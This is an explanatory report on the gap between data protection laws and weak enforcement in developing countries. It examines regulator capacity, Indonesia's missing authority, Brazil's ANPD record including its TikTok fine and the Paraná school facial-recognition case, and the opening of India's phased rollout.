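# Regulating AI in countries with strong laws and weak enforcement

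## What does it mean for law to be strong and enforcement weak?

Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share personal information. Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat their customers. Both have spread far beyond the rich world, often on the European Union's model. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson reported in *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face* that by 2022 about 71 percent of the world's countries had data protection legislation, including 61 percent of those in Africa. Public regulators are responsible for enforcing these laws, but in many countries that adopted them more recently, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the regulator is small, new or dependent on the government it should supervise. This gap between law and enforcement matters for artificial intelligence because systems that score borrowers,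 sort job applicants or recognise faces run on personal data, and in many places the same regulators will have to enforce any future AI laws.

Indonesia is a clear case. Its Personal Data Protection Law dates from October 2022. On 16 July 2026 President Prabowo Subianto signed the implementing regulation, which has 225 articles in twelve chapters, according to PPC Land's *Data controllers face 2% revenue fines under Indonesia's new data rules*. From 16 January 2027, companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 2 percent of annual revenue.

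The authority that should impose fines under Indonesia's 2022 data protection law does not exist. The law gave the government two years to set it up, but The Jakarta Post's *Govt moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (2024) reported that the deadline had passed without the presidential decree needed to create it. Drafting of the decree began in late 2022, and on 4 November 2026 it was still a draft on its way to the president, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). Until the authority opens, the communications ministry supervises in its place, and it has prepared a task force for the handover.

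The delay also hurts companies that want to comply. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, points out that the procedures for sending data abroad and the rules on impact assessments depend on the missing authority. For instance, a multinational needs the authority's approval to move data between its subsidiaries under binding internal rules, and nobody can grant that approval yet.

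### What the laws contain

Most of these statutes are modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU has applied since 2018. It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A controller must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people what it is doing, keep the data secure, keep records, report serious leaks to the regulator within 72 hours, and assess the risks before it starts anything especially intrusive. People have the right to see their data, have them corrected or, in some circumstances, erased, and refuse certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The regulator, an independent public body called the data protection authority, hears complaints, investigates, and can fine a controller up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

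Indonesia's regulation follows this closely, down to the 72 hours. *PDP Law Updates* (2026), a summary by the Jakarta law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, also shows how much the rules leave to the company's own judgement. The 72 hours start only once the controller has established with certainty that a breach happened. The controller also decides whether its processing is "large-scale" and so needs an impact assessment, though using AI is a separate trigger for one. Self-assessment is sensible, since no state could check every database in advance, but it depends on companies expecting that somebody may review their answers later.

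Consumer law covers some problems that data protection law does not. It applies whether or not personal data are involved, and it typically bans misleading advertising and unfair contract terms, holds suppliers liable for defective goods and services, and entitles buyers to a refund or compensation. A lending app could handle its customers' data lawfully and still break consumer law by hiding the interest rate. Consumer law is less useful for regulating what happens inside a company, because it seldom requires firms to document how their systems use data.

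### What a regulator needs

Enforcement capacity is a regulator's practical ability to detect, prove and correct breaches. It depends on staff, money, technical skill, independence, usable powers and reach over foreign companies, and a regulator can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Staff and money are the easiest to count. The broadest cross-country figures come from the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities. Its 2023 census, *Navigating the global data privacy landscape*, collected figures for 2022 from 78 of 137 members. Annual budgets ranged from under 1,000 dollars to over 300 million. 31 percent of the authorities had less than a million dollars, and another 28 percent had between one and five million. Staff ranged from two people to more than a thousand. A few very large authorities raised the average to 124, but the median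 authority had between 50 and 99 employees, and 42 percent had fewer than 50.

Even these figures overstate enforcement capacity, because 42 of the 78 respondents were European and the survey could not include countries without a regulator. Many of the authorities also do other work from the same budget, and 41 of them handle requests for government information. Resources follow national wealth and population fairly closely, and in figures from 2017 the authorities of Africa, the Middle East, and South and Central America had the lowest budgets and the fewest staff. Still, 56 authorities reported a bigger budget than the year before, and 49 reported more staff.

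Headcount also has to be judged relative to population or workload. A staff of sixty would be generous for Mauritius but very small for Nigeria. Employees per million inhabitants is a reasonable measure, and complaints per employee is probably better because it reflects how much work the staff receive.

Technical skill is harder to measure. In the census, 53 authorities ran internal training and 35 offered professional qualifications, but these figures are weak evidence of whether anyone on staff can read an app's source code or test a credit-scoring model. A better measure would be how many such people an authority employs and how long they stay. *Are Current Models of Data Protection Fit for Purpose?* (Pisa and Nwankwo 2021), which summarizes a roundtable of 30 experts, gives one reason for the shortage that a bigger budget would not fix. Regulators must often keep to civil-service pay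 scales, so private companies outbid them for the people they need.

An authority's independence depends on who appoints its head, who can dismiss them and who sets its budget. In the census, the government or head of state directly appointed the heads of 55 percent of authorities, up from 46 percent in 2020, and a legislative committee appointed about a fifth. Almost all authorities (96 percent) received state funding, which is normal for public bodies in Europe and elsewhere. Independence is at risk when a ministry can cut the funds of an authority that ought to investigate it. Drawing on a 2021 meeting of African and Latin American regulators and eight interviews, Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson found that funding concerns and threats to independence often reinforce each other in this way.

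In the census, about 94 percent of authorities could compel an organisation to hand over information, 84 percent could carry out mandatory searches on site, and 76 percent could impose fines. These figures don't measure whether authorities can use their powers effectively, and Argentina is the standard example of the difference. Eduardo Bertoni, who headed the country's authority from 2016 to 2020, explains in the foreword to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson that Congress passed a data protection law in 2000 with a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos, then worth 100,000 dollars. The law included no mechanism for updating the amount, and by 2022 inflation had reduced it to about 500 dollars. A useful measure of powers would therefore record the largest fine as a share of a big company's revenue, and how many orders and fines survive appeal and take effect.

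Regulators have the least reach over foreign companies, and many of the companies involved in AI are foreign. Only 32 of the 78 authorities reported any jurisdiction beyond their own borders. The participants in Pisa and Nwankwo's roundtable agreed that when regulators in poorer countries do act, they usually act against domestic firms. They cited WhatsApp, which in 2021 told European users that they did not have to share their data with its parent company, Facebook, but did not offer the same choice in any African country, although several had similar laws. The natural measures of reach are the share of an authority's cases that are against companies with no office or assets in the country, and the outcomes of those cases.

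### Why counts of fines mislead

Fines capture little of a regulator's work, but commentators like to rank regulators by them because they are public and expressed as a number. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the big technology companies for the whole EU, concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. Four large inquiries produced fines of more than 530 million euros, so a ranking based on fines would leave out almost all of the authority's work that year.

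Regulators also differ in what they are trying to do, and it is not always obvious which has the stronger enforcement record. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) compares laws against online misinformation, a neighbouring field. Singapore had issued 146 correction orders in 92 cases by July 2026, most of which required only a notice beside the disputed claim. The European Commission took almost two years to reach its first decision against a platform under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but it fined X 120 million euros.

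Counts of arrests and fines also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of wrongdoing. Abbas and colleagues describe South Korea, where the police made about 16 arrests over three years from 793 reports of sexual deepfakes, then caught 387 suspects in the first nine months of 2024. Public attention had grown, and the police had set up a dedicated task force. More offending may explain part of the rise, but some of these offences were probably happening before, unreported and uninvestigated. Similarly, a country with no fines may have excellent compliance or no inspectors.

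Raw caseloads are little better as a measure of enforcement. In the Global Privacy Assembly's census, the number of cases that authorities accepted for investigation ranges from zero to over 30,000. The census suggests this is partly because authorities mean different things by "investigate". Researchers could get better evidence by following a sample of complaints from start to finish and counting how many led the company to change what it did.

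### Lack of means and lack of will

A regulator may fail because the state cannot afford a better one or because the government does not want one. Money and training help in the first case but achieve little in the second.

Chowdhury and Das (2026), former civil servants from Bangladesh, argue in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that the gap between law and enforcement is structural and comes from a lack of means. Bangladesh's new AI policy provides for seven regulatory bodies. They expect one of these to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the ICT ministry, most with no background in machine learning. They add that the administration normally staffs new bodies this way and that it is not a sign of bad faith.

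Their account is persuasive for Bangladesh, but rich places underfund regulators too. In November 2026 Baden-Württemberg, one of Germany's wealthiest states, was planning to cut 40 percent of the posts in its data protection commissioner's office, according to Scheibchen's *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen* (2026). The commissioner argues in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal* that the plan breaches EU law. Liechtenstein's data protection authority has reduced its supervision for lack of resources, according to Vaterland's *Datenschutzstelle kontrolliert nur noch bei Vorfällen*. In Britain, critics have threatened the regulator with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Every regulator has to choose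 what to pursue, but regulators in poorer countries have much less capacity.

A rough way to tell the two causes apart is to ask what the missing step would cost. Hiring fifty engineers is expensive. Signing a decree, filling a vacant post or linking a fine to inflation costs almost nothing, so when a government leaves those undone for years, lack of money is an unlikely explanation. The test can fail, because a government may cite costs that are hard to judge from outside. Argentina's 2000 law called for the president to appoint a director with the Senate's approval. The president vetoed that article, citing the budget, and the office ended up inside the Ministry of Justice, under a director whom the minister could dismiss like any other employee. Money may really have been short, but the regulator was under the government's control until a 2017 reform placed it in an independent body with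 its own budget and a head whom the president could not remove without Congress.

### The expected penalty

Economists have a simple model of why weak enforcement breeds lawbreaking. A company that weighs up whether to comply faces an expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being sanctioned × size of the sanction

If complying costs more than that, breaking the law pays.

Under a law with Indonesia's ceiling of 2 percent of annual revenue, a hypothetical company with revenue of 50 million dollars faces a maximum fine of 1 million dollars. If compliance costs 100,000 dollars a year, the fine deters only if the yearly chance of receiving it is above 10 percent. If the country's authority can complete 50 investigations a year among 50,000 controllers, and every investigation ends in the maximum fine, the chance is 0.1 percent and the expected penalty is 1,000 dollars. To restore deterrence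 through the fine alone, the legislature would have to raise it to 100 million dollars, twice the company's revenue. Heavy fines cannot make up for such a small chance of receiving one. Argentina had the opposite problem, because even certain punishment would have cost only 500 dollars.

To sanction a breach, a regulator has to notice it, prove it, decide to act, and then defend the decision on appeal. The chances of success at each step multiply, so if each step succeeds half the time, about 6 percent of breaches lead to a sanction that stands. Each part of a regulator's capacity therefore matters a great deal. A regulator with plenty of inspectors but no technical skill notices breaches that it cannot prove. If it has both but lacks independence, it can prove breaches but is afraid to punish them.

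The arithmetic also supports the advice, repeated throughout Pisa and Nwankwo, to focus limited effort where the risk is highest. If the imaginary authority aims its 50 investigations at the 500 riskiest controllers, each of those faces a 10 percent chance of investigation, right at the threshold. Everyone else then has no reason to expect an investigation, unless companies cannot tell who is on the list. New authorities have to decide early where to focus, because many laws also require controllers to register. Some of the roundtable's participants thought registration would use up a new authority's time, while others wanted it early because it helps the authority understand who uses data locally and what kind they use.

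The formula leaves out companies' concern for their reputation, the fact that some managers obey the law because it is the law, and orders to stop using data, which can harm a company more than any fine. Sanctions can also come without a dedicated regulator. Rajah & Tann's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* counts at least 23 criminal and 7 civil cases under the Indonesian law, all brought without one.

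### Persuading first

Another tradition starts from the observation that most inspectors spend most of their time talking. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should begin with advice and persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to cooperate, first with a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, and finally the loss of its licence to operate. They drew these steps as a pyramid, with most of the activity at the wide, cheap base. A company that fixes the problem moves back down. The approach should suit a poor regulator, since a letter costs far less than a lawsuit and companies that mean to comply only need to be told how.

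Persuasion works partly because companies know the regulator can escalate. If they know it cannot, they have less reason to act on a friendly letter. Escalation also requires staff to check whether companies have complied. Singapore's correction orders roughly follow this pattern, with inexpensive notices first and penalties mostly for repeated or serious defiance, and the state is widely seen as able to follow through. Abbas and colleagues note that even there, repeated orders against a small number of people have raised concerns about selective use.

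Publicity gives a small regulator an inexpensive intermediate sanction. Participants in Pisa and Nwankwo's roundtable proposed public registers of offending companies, reasoning that a multinational may fear bad publicity more than a fine. Of the 78 authorities in the Global Privacy Assembly's census, 61 already named offenders, though they named only 615 organisations in total.

### Why countries pass laws they cannot yet enforce

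Trade is the simplest motive. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. Such a decision is valuable to a country that sells data processing to European clients, and Pisa and Nwankwo list it as one of two main drivers of India's legislation. The other was a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that made privacy a fundamental right and directed the government to write a law.

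EU adequacy decisions should reward the enforcement of data protection law as well as its drafting, but Argentina's history suggests that the reward for drafting can come first. Its government persuaded the EU that the data protection office inside the Ministry of Justice had been acting independently, and won the decision while the minister could still dismiss the office's director. Bertoni opposed that arrangement and spent years arguing for the change that came in 2017.

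The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. It works through two channels: companies may apply EU standards worldwide because one set of rules is cheaper than many, or other countries may copy the EU's laws. Countries that copy the laws cannot rely on companies to apply the same standards everywhere, as WhatsApp showed in 2021 when it treated Europeans and Africans differently. But copying a comprehensive statute is less work for a legislature than the American approach of passing separate privacy laws for separate sectors, each of which may take years. Most of the roundtable's participants preferred a comprehensive statute for that reason, despite their doubts about the GDPR's complexity.

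Outside advice also tends to strengthen law more than enforcement. Chowdhury and Das note that Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked on their AI policies with GIZ, the German development agency, and with UNESCO. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report that recommended putting cloud services first, and Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. Donors and consultants bring expertise, but they tend to deliver documents and leave others to pay inspectors' salaries ten years later.

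In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock offer a more general explanation. They call it isomorphic mimicry, after the harmless snakes that survive by looking like venomous ones. A government gains approval, loans and legitimacy by copying the outward form of a successful institution, whether or not the copy works, and the pressure to make it work then fades. The theory fits a law with no regulator fairly well. It can also be unfair, because every regulator exists on paper before it can do its job, and in the first few years a genuine attempt looks much like an imitation.

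The same book warns of premature load bearing, which means giving a new institution more work than it can handle, so that it fails before it grows strong. Suyash Rai of Carnegie India saw that danger in India's bill, which he told the roundtable would take the country "from 0 to 100 in one step". He wanted the government to create the authority by executive order before the law passed, so that the authority could learn the job first, and then to bring the duties into force in stages. South Africa had taken seven years to bring its law into effect after passing it.

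## How well has Brazil's data protection agency enforced the law?

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, took effect in September 2020, two years after Congress passed it, but the regulator opened only in November. This was not the order Rai recommended for India. The regulator, now called the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), has grown from 50 people in 2021 to more than 400, and in August 2026 it fined TikTok's owner R$153.7 million. But it has finished few of the cases it opened, and most of the organisations it has sanctioned are public bodies, which the law does not allow it to fine.

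### From the president's office to an agency

A special committee of Brazil's lower house planned the regulator as an autonomous federal body. The president vetoed that part of the law in 2018, arguing that it raised public spending and that only the president may propose such measures. Sarlet and Rodriguez (2023) report in *Alternatives for an adequate structuring of the national data protection authority (ANPD)* that the replacement text created the authority "without increase of expenditures" and placed it inside the Presidency. The executive was to reconsider this arrangement within two years, but under a decree that period began only when the authority's first head took office, in November 2020.

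The authority could decide cases without anyone's approval, but the Presidency supplied its budget, contracts and equipment. It began with 36 posts and borrowed all its staff from other public bodies, according to the ANPD's annual report, *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, urged Brazil in October 2020 to make the authority fully independent from the start. President Jair Bolsonaro then gave three of the five seats on its board to military officers, including its first head, the retired army colonel Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior. This worried critics because the board can demand information from government departments about the personal data they use. The research association Data Privacy Brasil found that, among economically advanced countries, only Russia and China had military members on their equivalent bodies.

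The agency gained independence in stages. It became a separate legal entity in 2022, and in January 2023 its administrative link moved from the Presidency to the Justice Ministry. On 17 September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency under the statute that governs Brazil's other regulators, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026. Directors now serve five years instead of four, and the agency gained 200 permanent specialist posts. The government strengthened the agency largely so that it could enforce a new law on children's safety online, enacted the same day it became a regulatory agency.

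The agency's position is not entirely secure. *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Costa, 2026) reported in September that technology companies feared a new Justice Ministry initiative would hollow out the agency's role in regulating platforms. Ortunho left on 6 November, and the term of another director, Miriam Wimmer, ends on 15 December. *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog* (Santiago, 2026) noted in July that successors were not guaranteed by the end of the year, though temporary appointees could fill the gap. That may be enough for daily business, but the board also decides appeals, so long vacancies would delay the agency's most contested cases.

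### How a case moves from monitoring to appeal

Most cases start with monitoring. The agency receives complaints from people whom a data controller has failed to answer, and reports of security incidents from controllers. It also monitors whole sectors and sets priorities in a two-year plan. At this stage officials mostly write letters asking an organisation to explain itself or fix a problem.

If the problem looks serious, the agency opens an inspection. Inspectors demand documents, question the organisation about its systems and set out their findings in a technical note. They can order preventive measures, such as suspending the use of the data, before anyone has decided on a penalty. A sanctions unit then considers whether to open a sanctioning proceeding, which begins with a formal notice of infraction and gives the organisation a chance to defend itself. If an organisation ignores the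 letters sent during monitoring, its case can go straight to the sanctions unit.

The enforcement department makes the first decision. It can issue a warning, publicise the infraction, order the blocking or deletion of data, suspend processing, or impose a fine of up to 2 percent of the company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million for each infraction. Public bodies can receive any of these sanctions except fines. The losing party has ten working days to appeal to the board.

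The agency's enforcement powers took years to set up. Sanctions took effect in 2021, and that year the agency (ANPD) adopted its rules of procedure, which it described in a presentation to Congress as the landmark of "responsive regulation", Ayres and Braithwaite's approach of trying persuasion first. But it had no method for calculating penalties until 2023, more than four years after Brazil passed its data protection law. TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, a law firm's review, points out that the agency could not start punishing anyone until it had that method.

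Decisions have been slow even since then. The ANPD measures the time from the notice of infraction to the first decision, which excludes the inspection before and the appeal after. The average was 474 days for the three cases it decided in 2023 and 609 days for the six it decided in 2024, against a baseline of 288 days. It was supposed to cut the average by a tenth in 2025, but could not calculate one because it decided no cases that year.

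### Six years in numbers

In November 2026 the agency published an 85-page review of its first six years. In *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, Queiroz (2026) examines the figures critically and contrasts the agency's growth with its results. Staff rose from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, or about two people per million inhabitants. The staff is still small for a country of Brazil's size, but several times that of the median authority in the Global Privacy Assembly's census.

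Few of the agency's staff had permanent posts there. Other public bodies had lent it 188 of them and could ask for them back, and another 171 were temporary. Together, these two groups made up 87 percent of the workforce. The agency had not yet filled the posts in its own specialist career. Staff turnover was 27.6 percent in 2025, which the agency counted as a success because its target was to stay below 35 percent. In 2024 it got permission to hire 213 temporary staff for up to five years, but it spent 2025 selecting them and did not expect them to start until 2026.

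The agency has lacked administrators as well as money. In 2025 it completed about a third of its planned purchases, or just under half by value, although it reported that some of the rest were close to completion. An institution that starts without staff and still has few administrators of its own struggles to buy things even when it has the budget, so more funding does not immediately fix the problem.

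The agency opened 70 inspections in six years, about 12 a year, and 36 sanctioning proceedings. By October 2026 it had concluded eight of the proceedings and was still working on 28. But the annual report and TozziniFreire both list nine first decisions in 2023 and 2024 alone, eight of which ended in sanctions and one of which the agency shelved. The count of eight concluded proceedings may leave out the shelved case and the TikTok fine, which could still be appealed.

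The small number of cases the agency opened before 2026 is a better reason to criticize it than the share still open. By the end of July 2026 it had opened 24 sanctioning proceedings that year, according to the lawyer Palhares (2026), who calls its new approach "demanding". If Palhares and the agency count in the same way, it had opened only about 12 in all the years before. Most of the unfinished cases were therefore less than a year old, too recent to expect decisions at the agency's usual speed.

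Companies were very unlikely to be punished in those earlier years. In the two years to June 2025 the agency received 9,629 complaints and petitions, about nineteen times as many as in its previous monitoring cycle, and opened 35 inspections and three sanctioning proceedings. That is roughly one proceeding for every 3,200 requests. Many requests were surely groundless or repeated, so the chance of punishment for a company that broke the law was higher than this. But it was still low enough that the expected penalty gave companies little reason to fear the agency's fines.

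### What most of the proceedings are about

Of the 36 proceedings, 21 (58 percent) concern organisations that did not reply to a letter. The agency had checked whether 56 organisations met two of the law's simplest duties, which are to name a data protection officer, who handles questions about personal data, and to offer the public a way to make contact. By June 2026, 27 had complied in full, eight, including Google and the food delivery company iFood, still had something to fix, and 21 had not answered, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026).

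Of the 21 that did not answer, 19 are public bodies, including the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples, the electoral court of the state of Roraima, the traffic departments of Amapá and Maranhão, a port company and several federal colleges. About half of the 39 public bodies in the sample failed to answer, compared with about an eighth of the 17 companies. The absence of fines probably explains part of the difference, though some public bodies may have had no one responsible for handling the letter.

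The earlier decisions fit the same pattern. Seven of the nine organisations in the 2023 and 2024 cases were public, including the Health Ministry and the national social security institute. The health service for São Paulo's state employees stored the data of employees and their dependants insecurely and did not properly tell them about a breach. The agency gave it two warnings and ordered it to improve its security and communication. According to TozziniFreire, the only fine in these cases was R$14,400, against Telekall, a small private company.

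Excluding cases over unanswered letters, the agency opened 15 proceedings in six years. Several of these deal with serious harm. The agency is investigating the telecoms operator Claro on suspicion of sharing too much customer data with Serasa, a credit bureau. It is also investigating a health institute after an incident exposed information on about 500,000 patients. Another case, against the city government of Feira de Santana, in Bahia, concerns the publication of personal information about more than 600 people living with HIV or other conditions. Opening a case does not establish guilt, and these cases are harder to prove than a failure to reply.

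Rule-making has been even slower. By October 2026, the agency had finished or closed two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. Another 16 were under way and one had not started. The unfinished items cover people's rights over their data, data sharing between government departments, biometrics, health data, minimum security standards and AI. The LGPD already applies in these areas, but without detailed rules, inspectors have to argue each case from general principles, and companies have more room to dispute the result.

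### The TikTok fine

The case against TikTok began as an inspection, and the inspectors reported their findings in a 2024 technical note. They examined both the video feed that anyone in Brazil could open without an account and the feed linked to a user's profile. The ANPD (2026) concluded that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had processed the data of children and adolescents in both feeds without a valid legal ground.

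The decision, published on 25 August 2026, lists five infractions. Two concern the feed available without an account, where ByteDance had no legal ground for using minors' data and took no adequate steps to prevent that use. Two concern registration, where it had no legal ground for using minors' data to create accounts and did not keep minors from signing up. The fifth is that ByteDance could not show that its protective measures worked, with or without an account.

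That last infraction matters for any regulator with few technicians. The LGPD requires a controller to demonstrate that its measures are effective, and the enforcement department found that TikTok's evidence was missing, so it did not have to prove from the outside how well the age barriers performed.

The fine of R$153.7 million is more than ten thousand times the one against Telekall, and about three fifths of the R$250 million maximum for five infractions. Ávila (2026) argues in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou* that anyone reading the LGPD could have predicted such a sum, and that compliance is now a matter of cash and balance sheets. This is plausible for large companies, though one large fine is little evidence of how likely the next one is.

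ByteDance must also delete the data it collected unlawfully. According to Correio do Brasil's *ANPD multa TikTok por falhas na proteção de dados de menores* (2026), the order extends to the data of registered users aged 13 to 18 if nobody names a legal representative for them within 60 working days.

The fine punishes past conduct, and a separate compliance plan governs what TikTok does from now on. ByteDance agreed to give accounts of under-16s the strictest privacy settings automatically, let only a parent or guardian loosen them, and strengthen parental controls and content filters. In Brazil, people without an account will be able to watch for at most 12 hours, will see no advertising and only videos suitable for all ages, and will not be able to comment, post or follow anyone. TikTok will also collect less data about them. The board approved the plan in a ruling on an earlier appeal,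 on the day the fine became public, but said ByteDance must also meet the age-check requirements of the children's safety law.

ByteDance could appeal against the fine itself to the board within ten working days of being notified on 24 August. Queiroz notes that the six-year balance leaves unclear whether the company has paid, though it does record that inspectors were still checking whether ByteDance had carried out the orders. Until ByteDance pays or can no longer appeal, the fine is best read as evidence that the agency can build a case against a large foreign company.

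### Facial recognition in Paraná's schools

The agency's other prominent case of 2026 is against the state government of Paraná, in southern Brazil, where public schools used facial recognition to take attendance. The schools photographed each pupil three times to create a biometric record. Teachers then photographed the class, and software recognised the faces and marked the register. In 2021 the project covered 2,136 schools and about a million pupils. Celepar, the state's IT company, ran it with a private contractor, Valid, under a contract worth about R$12.1 million including later additions.

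*Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) describes the agency's 52-page technical note. The education department relied on its own resolution as the legal basis for collecting the images. The agency found this insufficient because the LGPD sets stricter conditions for biometric data and requires controllers to act in the best interest of children.

It also questioned whether the schools needed the technology. The department argued that the system saved teachers time, but produced no study to support this, either before or after introducing it. Its own resolution told teachers to take the register by hand when the internet failed, so a less intrusive method was already in use.

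The department's impact assessment also did not adequately show that security controls worked, who had access to the images, how the department supervised its suppliers or how reliable the algorithms were. Impact assessments are the main tool in data protection law for examining an AI system before it harms anyone. Paraná had written one, but nobody outside the state government tested it until an inspector asked about it.

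The agency also found obstruction, and even basic facts were hard to establish. The complaint that opened the case dated the system to 2021, while the department gave May 2023 in one answer and August 2023 in another. The department never supplied current pupil numbers for the period after the system became permanent, and did not clearly explain how the trial became a lasting programme.

On 6 August 2026 the agency ordered every school in the state network to stop recording biometric attendance. It then opened a sanctioning proceeding, and the state has until 15 December to present its defence. The agency cannot fine a state department, so the suspension will probably be its most consequential action in this case. By the state's account, the system had become permanent more than three years before the order. Public prosecutors had already sued over the project in 2025.

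Compliance with the order may also become harder to supervise because Paraná is privatising Celepar. The agency's case does not concern the sale, but Queiroz reasonably asks how the state will oversee a private company handling pupils' data if it could not show it had control while it owned the company.

### Slowness and the case for correction first

The agency prefers to advise, warn and correct before it punishes, and some evidence suggests this works. Nearly half of the organisations in its data protection officer check complied after letters alone. A sanctioning proceeding against each of the 27 would have taken far more staff time for the same result. The TikTok plan changed how the service treats millions of young users, which a fine alone would not have done. Sarlet and Rodriguez also favour this approach, and want the state to reward good practice and endorse sound self-regulation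 as well as punish.

Queiroz mainly objects that the agency cannot show how often persuasion succeeds. The agency counts 13 guides, 20 calls for input and 18 public consultations over its lifetime, but these figures don't measure whether any company stopped misusing data. The objection is fair, and the agency could answer it by reporting how many orders organisations obeyed and how long they took to comply.

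The correction-first approach also does not explain why cases that had already reached the sanctions stage took 609 days to get a first decision, or why the agency decided none in 2025. The delays look like the result of a staff shortage. The agency planned to improve in 2026 through more seconded staff, more temporary staff and better procedures. Its ombudsman's report for 2025, the *Relatório de Gestão da Ouvidoria*, describes a reduced team facing more demand. Proceedings also jumped in 2026, when the new staff were arriving, which suggests the same cause.

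The agency also has little to threaten public bodies with if persuasion fails. Puchta (2026), in *Além das multas*, argues that the agency's strength depends less on fines than on its administrative structure, people who know their rights, and technical skill in security. Rising complaints suggest that more people know their rights. But the 19 public bodies that ignored the agency's letters had the strongest reason to cooperate, since the agency is a fellow public body. The agency's handling of those 21 proceedings will test its method better than the TikTok fine did, because the cases are simple to prove and leave it little excuse for delay.

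### Children's safety and the AI centre

The agency has taken on a second law while still clearing this backlog. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA Digital), enacted in September 2025, requires digital platforms to prevent and reduce risks to children, with rules on parental supervision, age checks, video games and advertising. The agency writes the detailed rules, inspects companies and issues technical standards. It reopened its regulatory agenda to add this work, which helps explain why so few of the older items are complete.

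Age checks create a conflict between the agency's two laws. A platform that must know which users are children has a reason to collect identity documents and face scans from everyone. In response, agency officials said at a seminar that companies should collect only the data they need and should not reuse age data for other purposes (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). The agency is monitoring how app stores and operating systems pass on age signals and amending its inspection and sanction rules to cover the new duties.

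The children's law adds the kind of load that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock warn about. It also brought the agency new status and specialist posts, without which its data protection work might have stayed as weak as before. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the agency divides its staff between the two jobs, and the six-year balance does not settle that.

The agency handles AI cases under both laws. It has issued orders on Meta's AI training and on a project that scanned people's irises, and it is monitoring generative tools that produce sexualised images of people without their consent. To handle such cases, it is setting up an AI centre in the innovation laboratory of its technology department. Lucas Anjos, who heads the department, wants the centre to provide computing infrastructure and trained specialists so that the agency can analyse AI systems itself, whatever happens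 to the AI bill in Congress. The department's team grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September.

The agency is also learning from a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Three companies, in medical diagnosis, transport and financial security, are working with it on how to make automated decisions transparent and explainable. The LGPD gives people the right to ask for a review of decisions that a machine makes alone, which is of little use if nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made. A second round in 2027 should cover technology for the children's law.

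How much the centre helps enforcement will depend on whether it can test what companies submit. Jorge Fontelles, an inspection official, told the same seminar that companies' data protection reports must describe what they really do with data. In Paraná's schools, inspectors could establish that proof of the algorithm's reliability was missing, but a specialist team could have measured how often the algorithm confused one pupil with another. Such skills take years to build, and the agency's temporary recruits can stay for at most five years.

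## What happens when a law has no working regulator, as in India?

Brazil's agency has too few people for its work, but India's Data Protection Board had none in mid-November 2026. The Board had legally existed for a year, but the government had not appointed a chairperson or any members. Its job is to enforce a data protection law for about 1.4 billion people, and most of that law takes effect on 13 May 2027.

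### The timetable

Parliament passed *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* in response to the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, and the Ministry of Law and Justice published it in August 2023. The Act let the government decide when each part would take effect, and for two years the government started none of them. In September 2025, the Delhi High Court (2025) heard that the government had still not issued the notification needed to start them.

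The notification came on 13 November 2025, along with detailed Rules. It divides the Act into three phases, according to the official text reproduced in MYND Integrated Solutions' *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025).

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The Board's legal existence, the government's power to write rules, a bar on civil lawsuits, and a change to the freedom of information law |
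| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the power to look into breaches of their registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | Controllers' duties, people's rights, complaints, inquiries, penalties and appeals |

The freedom of information change lets officials refuse a request for any "information which relates to personal information". PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's explainer, says public bodies can still release such information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Even so, officials got broader grounds to withhold information eighteen months before citizens get any right over their own data.

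According to the explainer, the start is phased because organisations need time to adjust their systems. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said he wanted a smooth rollout that would not disrupt the digital economy, according to Storyboard18's *Centre moves to operationalise data protection board as industry consultations continue*. In IAPP's *With rules finalized, India's DPDPA takes force*, a privacy lawyer at the software company Progress calls the phased approach realistic for a country with such varied organisations. The eighteen months India allows is shorter than the two years the EU gave companies to prepare for the GDPR.

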